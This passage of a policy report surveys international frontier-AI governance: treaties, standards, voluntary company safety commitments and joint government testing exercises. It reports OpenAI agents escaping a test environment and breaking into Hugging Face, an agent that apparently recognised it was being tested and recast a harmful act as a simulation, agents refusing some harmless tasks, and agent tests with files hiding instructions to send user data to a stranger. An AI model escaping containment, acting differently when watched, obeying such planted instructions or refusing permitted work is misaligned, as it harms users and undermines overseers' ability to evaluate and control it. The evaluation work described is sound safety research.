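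Some participants would like the result to look much more like a frontier safety framework. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) calls for independent tests of new systems against agreed capability thresholds before release, published safety protocols and incident reports. Finlay wrote it with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and the two led the Geneva discussions on safe AI. An agreement on these terms would satisfy the instrument test and give developers clear tasks, but nobody had secured one by early December 2026. The first co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

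### Technical standards and military declarations

Technical standards are far more detailed than anything to come out of Geneva, but most are not specifically about frontier AI safety. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. Auditors can certify hospitals against it as well as frontier developers. The Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is also general in scope. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes it as voluntary guidance that could apply to advanced models.

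A standard gains force when a law refers to it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The law then depends on the standards being finished. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a Commission proposal to delay the high-risk rules and tie the delay to the readiness of standards. The amended law moved the start to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's proposal did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

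The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and about 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Neither is legally binding. Both cover armed forces' use of AI of any kind, including simple systems, and include commitments on matters such as legal review, testing and human responsibility. The harms from military AI could be severe, but both documents are addressed mainly to states, and frontier models are only a small part of what they cover.

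Most civilian frameworks don't cover military AI. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and Qiao and colleagues exclude military uses from their study of frontier risk. A frontier model version built only for military use can therefore be exempt from rules that apply to the civilian version.

| Instrument | Object | Hazard | Addressees | Instrument used | Legal status, early December 2026 |
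|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan | Next generation of frontier models | Severe | States and developers | Testing | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima code | Most advanced systems | Mixed | Developers | Testing and disclosure | Voluntary |
| OECD reporting framework | Advanced AI and its applications | Mixed | Any organisation that develops, provides or deploys advanced AI | Disclosure without verification | Voluntary |
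| Council of Europe convention | AI in general | Harm to rights, democracy and the rule of law | States | Risk assessment, some testing | Not in force on 23 October |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Most capable general-purpose models | Mostly severe | Developers | Threshold, testing, disclosure to the regulator | Binding and enforceable |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Most capable general-purpose models | Mostly severe | Developers | Testing and disclosure to the regulator | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
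| UN Global Dialogue | AI in general | Mixed | States, with others taking part | Discussion | No obligations |
| ISO and NIST standards | AI in general | Mixed | Any organisation | Management procedures, sometimes audits | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| Military declarations | Military AI | Often severe | States | Legal review, testing | Not binding |

### Three hard cases

The 2025 Paris summit statement is part of the history of the summits, but it is not a frontier safety framework. It was mostly about economic and social benefits. That alone would not disqualify it, since the Seoul summit also had economic aims. But without their economic passages, the Seoul texts would still contain quite a lot that passes the tests, including the work on thresholds, while the Paris statement would contain much less. Özcan and colleagues note that the Paris statement endorsed open-source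 AI for the public without treating advanced AI separately from other applications.

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties meet the tests, and they bind American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU, but no American or Chinese official agreed to them. The Act is best classed as a regional rule with international effects, since it is shared by the 27 member states and can change what a company in California does without obliging the US government to do anything.

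The incidents of 2026 have exposed another limit of the EU AI Act. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and what they have changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. This is presumably because the Act regulates models through the European market, and a model still being tested may not have reached any market. An agreement with the government of the country where the test took place would not have this gap.

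A code that covers both everyday and severe harms has to be assessed one duty at a time. This is easy with the EU's Code of Practice, which covers copyright and systemic risk in separate chapters. Systemic risk includes threats to fundamental rights, but the safety and security chapter still counts because developers must address the severe risks too. The Hiroshima code covers severe and everyday harms in the same list of actions, so a company could file a long report on privacy and labelling with only a few lines on biological weapons. The 60 reports are therefore evidence of participation, but not that all 60 organisations are managing severe risks.

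The tests sort agreements but do not rank harms, and a country may reasonably spend most of its effort on harms that fall outside them. At Geneva, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) named harm to children as well as attacks on power grids, and many governments see harm to children far more often.

### When overlap helps

Overlap between instruments saves effort when the same work satisfies several of them. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so those companies will not face a second set of European rules. The safety and security chapter requires a written safety framework, and a developer can adapt the policy it published after the Seoul summit. The OECD designed version 2.0 of its questionnaire to fit with other risk-management approaches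 and voluntary commitments.

The OECD warns that filing a report with it does not count as compliance with any other framework, or as equivalent to compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code and reported to the OECD, so each has to explain how it assesses risks in two different formats. Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because the EU's AI Office may need confidential details, which the OECD forbids in its public reports. A common set of questions, with a confidential annex for the regulator, would remove much of the remaining repetition. Small developers would gain most, since they have fewer staff to fill in forms.

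Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to build a common baseline from six existing sources: the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the standards of ISO and NIST. This would reduce the burden on developers if regulators accepted one answer for several purposes, but otherwise it would give them another document to follow.

Repeating a test is easier to justify than repeating a questionnaire, because a second team of evaluators may find a dangerous capability that the first one missed, while a second questionnaire usually yields the same answers. Qiao and colleagues recommend coordinating evaluations so that their results are comparable. Governments could do this and still let more than one team test the same model.

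## Safety commitments that companies make to governments

Most of developers' international commitments on frontier AI safety are voluntary. Some are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them, but others are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has six parts: who makes it, who receives it, what the company will do, what triggers the duty, when it is due, and who can check that it was kept. In a hypothetical example, a company promises to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to any model that scores above 60 per cent on an agreed test of hacking skill, at least 30 days before release, and the institute publishes the date access began. If the company releases such a model only ten days after that date, anyone can compare the dates and see that it broke the commitment.

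If any part of the promise were missing, the company could evade it more easily. Without the 30-day requirement, it could hand over the model the night before release. Without the score, it could decide that the model was not dangerous enough for the promise to apply. If the institute kept the date secret, only the institute and the company would know of a breach, and the institute might stay quiet for fear of losing access to the next model. If the promise had no recipient, no specific party would have grounds to complain.

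A commitment is precise enough to be broken when it is clear in advance what would breach it and someone other than the company can verify whether that has happened. "We will develop AI responsibly" meets neither condition. It may still guide a company that wants to behave well, but outsiders cannot use it to hold an unwilling company to account.

Precise commitments can still be weak. A threshold based on a test score can go out of date within months, and a developer can tune a model to score just below it. A commitment can also be precise but nearly worthless, such as one to publish a safety policy by a set date regardless of what the policy contains.

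### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK government announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, which it hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies had agreed to them:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
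- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considered the absence of the other Chinese companies a substantial limitation. MLex (2025) reported that two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the number of signatories to 20, including three Chinese companies but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

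AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, opens with each company's promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which met in France on 10 February 2025. This is the only promise with a date, and anyone can check whether a company met it. But the text sets no separate deadline for companies that joined later, so the four that joined in February 2025 had either three days to publish or no deadline at all.

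The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices". These include testing by internal and external red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and ways for users to recognise AI-made audio and images. Seven American companies had already promised the Biden White House the same eight things in July 2023. The Seoul commitments added eight numbered clauses about severe risk.

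**Risk assessment (clause I).** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. That qualifier matters because a model can do harm before release. Someone may steal it, or it may get out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The assessments should consider a model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well its safeguards work.

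**Thresholds (clause II).** Each company will set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and will monitor how close its models are to them. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should set the thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". A note at the end of the text states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should assess this.

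**Safeguards and security (clause III).** Companies will explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The best practices include investing in defences against hackers and disloyal staff, but neither clause III nor the best practices specify how strong the defences must be.

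Clause IV, on stopping, is the most important promise. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue to develop and deploy it only "if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can bring the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

**Investment and responsibility (clauses V and VI).** Companies promise to keep improving their ability to meet the earlier commitments, and to assign roles and enough resources to that work. A breach would be hard to prove because the text sets no minimum for either improvement or resources.

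**Openness (clauses VII and VIII).** Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share the more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and check that they follow their own frameworks, so a company that allows no outside checks can satisfy clause VIII by saying so.

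Clause IV specifies who is bound, what they must do and what triggers the obligation, but the company controls the trigger because it chooses the threshold, runs the assessment and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. If a company deployed an intolerably dangerous model by mistake, it would probably believe that it had kept its promise, and an outsider without access to the model would struggle to prove that it hadn't.

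The introduction to the text weakens clause IV further. It allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as the science does, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this includes the promise to stop, and leaves companies with a fixed commitment only to the three broad outcomes of managing risks effectively, being accountable for doing so and being appropriately open about it. A company could then drop its promise to stop, publish its reasons and argue that it was still within the commitments.

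### From a clause to a safety framework

Some companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitments let governments expect from many developers what only a few had done before, though the 12 include none of the three Chinese signatories.

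OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of how a company puts clause IV into practice. The version that OpenAI published in April 2025 tracked three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each area it described two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reached High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reached Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention.

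OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards in place before it deployed a High model. A Critical model also needed them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Seoul text includes none of this. An outside expert could use the description of High to test a model with novices and argue that OpenAI had misclassified it.

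Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on whether they did, after advice from a group of its own staff. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

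Under that last provision, OpenAI's restraint depends partly on its rivals' restraint. That makes sense for a company in a race, but clause IV of the Seoul commitments has no exception for what competitors do.

### Four later sets of promises

#### The Chinese industry alliance

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and set up teams to manage safety risks. They also promised to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to invest in frontier safety research.

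Much of this resembles the best practices that companies affirmed in Seoul, but it lacks the thresholds and the promise to stop, which are the core of Seoul's numbered clauses. However, the signatories include several of the strongest Chinese developers, which never joined the Seoul commitments.

The Chinese companies formally made these promises through an industry alliance, but the alliance has close ties to the government. China also generally requires providers of chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, although these checks have focused on forbidden content. A Chinese company may therefore have more to lose than an American one by ignoring a voluntary promise.

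#### New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, foreign AI developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam and BharatGen promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, particularly those of poorer countries. These commitments have little to do with severe risk.

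The promise about languages is more relevant to frontier safety, because a developer that trains and tests its safeguards mainly in English may not notice that users can bypass them in another language. But a company could fully keep both promises without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). He called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which are not party to the accord.

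The accord has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company puts controls on its models, and an internal team monitors them. An independent auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee considers reports from the team and the auditor.

Auditors check large companies' financial accounts in much the same way, but they work to accounting standards that the client did not write, and they can lose their licence for careless work. AI safety auditing has no equivalent standards or licensing yet, so the value of an audit depends heavily on which auditor a company picks and what it lets the auditor see.

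The accord initially had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

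These deadlines make it possible to tell whether companies have kept parts of the accord. On 1 January 2027, for example, a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. Other parts are less strict. According to the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The companies write the minimum standards themselves, and Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

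The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents gained this kind of access in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. But none of the accord's four layers includes a threshold for intolerable risk or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. If an auditor reported that a company's controls had failed, the company would still be free under the accord to release the model.

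#### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with participants (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

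It is unclear who has committed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI. News reports said companies had signed or agreed to them, but Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only as participants in the work. OpenAI's George Osborne is quoted as welcoming the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them. The principles are not a commitment to any government, although the prime minister attended their launch at Buckingham Palace.

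Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. One is about frontier AI: "Prudence at the frontier is common sense." Others concern human accountability when the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The rest include fair sharing of benefits, fulfilling work and better education. Ditchley did not intend the principles as regulation, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow them.

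Some of the detail under the headings is more usable. For example, anyone affected by a very serious decision that AI helped to make, in fields such as medicine or justice, should be able to appeal to a human. Thesis9 notes that if a company endorsed the principles and then sold a system for such decisions without a way to appeal, critics could point to the contradiction. No comparable test exists for prudence at the frontier, because a company can call almost any pace prudent.

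#### The five sets compared

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese alliance (December 2024) | New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | 20 companies from six countries | 17 Chinese companies | Indian and foreign developers | Six American companies | Unclear; several large companies took part |
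| To whom | Announced by the UK and South Korea | An industry body close to the government | Announced at a summit hosted by India | The US president | The public |
| What act | Publish a safety framework, assess risks, stop if safeguards fail | Set up safety teams, test models, protect data, disclose limits | Share findings on AI use, test in more languages | Controls, internal monitoring, outside audit, board review | Follow ten general principles |
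| On what trigger | A threshold that each company sets | No risk threshold | No risk threshold | None; applies whatever a model can do | Mostly none |
| By what date | Framework by February 2025 | No common deadline | No common deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Who can check | Anyone, for publication; mainly the company, for the rest | No independent inspector | No independent inspector | An auditor that the company hires, and its board | Nobody appointed |

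The newer promises are stronger than the older ones in some ways and weaker in others. The White House accord has better deadlines and a firmer role for outsiders than the Seoul commitments, but only in the Seoul commitments do companies say they might have to stop developing or deploying a model. Six companies signed both, so they have promised to stop if necessary and to hire an auditor, but in separate documents. If the two promises were combined, the auditor could check whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold as well as whether its controls worked.

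### The case for voluntary promises

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can make laws. The first deadlines under the White House accord fall 93 days after the signing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. This comparison slightly overstates the accord's advantage, because hiring an auditor is a smaller step than giving a regulator the power to fine companies and withdraw models. But frontier models change so much in five years that a quick, modest measure can be worth having.

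Voluntary commitments can also include companies outside a government's jurisdiction. The British Parliament cannot easily regulate how a company in Beijing trains its models, but the British government could invite Zhipu to sign commitments in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment argues that voluntary commitments could lead to an informal international consensus within the industry. In its view, they establish a minimum level of agreement on the measures needed to prevent the most serious risks, without replacing regulation.

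Safety commitments are also easier to revise than laws. A company that discovers a new kind of danger can add it to its safety framework within weeks, whereas a legislature might need a year to add it to a statute. Early on, when nobody knows which tests work, this flexibility lets companies try different methods and copy the best. But a company can also use the same flexibility to remove a safeguard that has become inconvenient.

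The best argument for voluntary promises may be that they can become law. The White House accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. This has already partly happened with safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires one from signatories whose models carry systemic risk, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and fines those that do not. Lawmakers' work was easier because developers had already shown that writing such frameworks was feasible.

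Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as an important step, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them (Tech Monitor, 2024). On this view, the commitments are an early version of the rules, and their success depends on whether further regulation follows.

### The case against

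The main objection to voluntary promises is that they bind a company least when it has the most to gain from breaking them. As in the two-party game, a penalty deters a self-interested company only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. The only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is lost trust and business.

Suppose a company has promised to hire an auditor, which would cost $10 million, and everyone would notice if it didn't. The company will keep its promise if breaking it would do more than $10 million of damage to its reputation. Now suppose it has also promised to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold. Its new flagship model crosses it, holding the model back would cost $2 billion, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of finding out if the company releases it anyway. The damage to its reputation would then have to exceed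 $20 billion for the company to keep its promise. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because stopping costs far more than publishing a policy and it is much harder for outsiders to tell when a company should have stopped.

Companies care about more than this calculation. Many of their leaders and staff are frightened of the technology, and employees may leave or speak out if their employer breaks a safety commitment. A commitment can also give these people a stronger case in internal arguments. This effect depends on who runs the company, so governments cannot count on it to last.

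The history of the promise to stop supports the objection. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, included a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development if it both led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. This argument, which may well be right, is the lone-restraint problem from the two-party game. It shows that even a company founded to make AI safer did not want to be bound to stop alone.

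Vague promises can also make progress look greater than it is. Politicians presented the Bletchley summit as having secured pre-release testing of new models. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of four major developers had yet to give the UK's institute the access they had agreed to. The published plan set no deadline for handing over models, so it was hard to say that any of them was late.

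Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles when they came out, but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. He said governments had been courting AI firms with incentives while the firms warned about their own products (Thesis9 reports his remarks). Trump's praise for the accord rather supports Russell's complaint. The president told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to Rugaber and colleagues.

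One partial remedy is a conditional promise, in which a developer agrees to hold back any model above a certain level of capability as long as its main rivals do the same. The developer would then risk much less by promising, and its promise would be easier to believe. Each company would still need to know what the others were doing, and competitors that agreed to delay products might need protection from competition law. A government could meet both needs by collecting the evidence and approving the agreement.

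Laws like California's penalize companies for breaking safety commitments that previously carried no penalty. But each company writes its own framework, so the penalty gives it a reason to write a looser one. Lawmakers can prevent this only by having someone other than the company set the threshold. Under every voluntary commitment so far, companies have set their own.

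## Joint testing and shared scientific reports

A threshold for dangerous capability is useful only if a test can reliably show whether a model has crossed it. If British and Singaporean testers get different scores from the same model, its developer can cite the lower one. Governments have therefore tried to reach a common view of the evidence, even where they would respond to it differently.

Governments can agree on evidence more easily than on policy, because agreeing on evidence doesn't commit them to a policy. A government can accept that a model helps with fraud half the time and still decide not to regulate it. The EU and the United States have very different rules for frontier AI, yet their testing bodies belong to the same network. Politics still affects the evidence, because someone has to choose which harms to test for and in which languages.

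Governments pursue shared evidence in two ways. Their institutes test models together, and they ask scientists to review what research has found.

### The Network and its new name

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not from China or India.

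In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government presented this as a stronger focus on the science of measurement (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported it under the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The British institute had already replaced the word with "security", and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 NIST, that centre's parent body, also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, whose expanded goals include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

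The American centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That statement does not mention severe risk, although the commerce secretary has also instructed the centre to improve the security of AI systems. It is hard to imagine China joining a network when a founding member describes its purpose this way.

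The new name describes the Network's work more accurately, since even its early tests were mainly about method. But its output has also changed. The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found none since.

### Three joint exercises

#### The pilot

The first exercise was a trial run in October and November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, on which the model did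 best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The institutes knew these tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same score when testing the same model, and at first the scores differed.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | How it prompted the model on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
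| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

#### Ten languages

Singapore led the next exercise, in early 2025, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), though some languages were tested on only part of it. The institutes produced more than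 6,000 new prompt translations.

Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored lower than several other languages.

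A third model graded the same answers, and its grades differed from the human grades in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Human judgement also had problems. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law because the copyright had expired in 2016.

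#### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands.

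One strand, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger, or a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post.

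The larger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. Even the best results were below those for the weakest category in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not carry it out. This happened in about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English.

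The agents sometimes looked safer because they were less capable. Canada's reviewers found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but did not finish it because they could not operate the tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improved. Agents also showed signs of recognising the test. One created a false identity for a US social security number application, then described this as a simulation and advised using such simulations ethically.

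The British, European and Australian institutes ran the other strand, which tested hacking. They tested two open models on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In each task, the model had to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text. The standard run allowed ten attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected scores more than any setting the institutes varied.

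More randomness in the output lowered one model's score and left the other's almost unchanged. The affected model is Model E in the report's analysis but Model F in its list of key findings. The report's data support the analysis.

#### Who ran the tests

The work was unevenly divided. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role and found that, in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them. For the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Either way, a country that cannot repeat a test has to trust the one that ran it, so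 the evidence is less fully shared.

The exercises also differ from pre-release testing. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to NIST, and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards. NIST described the work on o1 as "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work lets the institutes cover more risks, but they would have to repeat each other's tests to find out whether they get the same results.

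### How one model gets two scores

Institutes in two countries can test the same model for hacking skill and get different results because they use different versions of it. One institute may use a version that a hosting company has compressed to save money, or one that can handle less text at a time.

Two institutes testing the same model can get different scores because each writes its own prompt. On SQuAD2.0, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Both scores were valid, but the American one was closer to the best the model could do, while the British one showed how it performed with little help.

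Test results also depend on the agent's tools and on limits such as the maximum answer length. An agent that cannot run code may fail a task it could otherwise solve, although the agents in the hacking strand usually worked around a missing tool. Singapore's first score on GSM8K was low because of differences in answer-length limits and in how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the three teams read one another's code and transcripts, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, although the model had not changed.

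The test itself may be faulty. In one Intercode task, agents were instructed to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed because of the error. An institute that had corrected the name would have rated the model as more capable.

The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20 per cent and ten attempts, that is 89 per cent. One institute could report the average success rate, 20 per cent, while another could count every task solved at least once and report 89 per cent. A third, requiring success in at least three of five attempts, would report 6 per cent. This problem arose in the hacking strand, where one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on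 some attempts and failed them on others. The right figure depends on how the model would be used. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a company that wants to automate its accounts needs success nearly every time.

Finally, the results depend on who or what grades the answers. Suppose human reviewers pass 46 per cent of an agent's actions as safe. An automated grader that accepts all of those, and wrongly accepts a fifth of the rest, would report a pass rate of 46 + 54/5, or about 57 per cent. In the exercise on agents, automated graders disagreed with humans 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the grader and language, and were usually more lenient.

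### What the Network now recommends

In February 2026 the Network set out eight points on which its members agreed, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- state what they want to find out before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its typical performance
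- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

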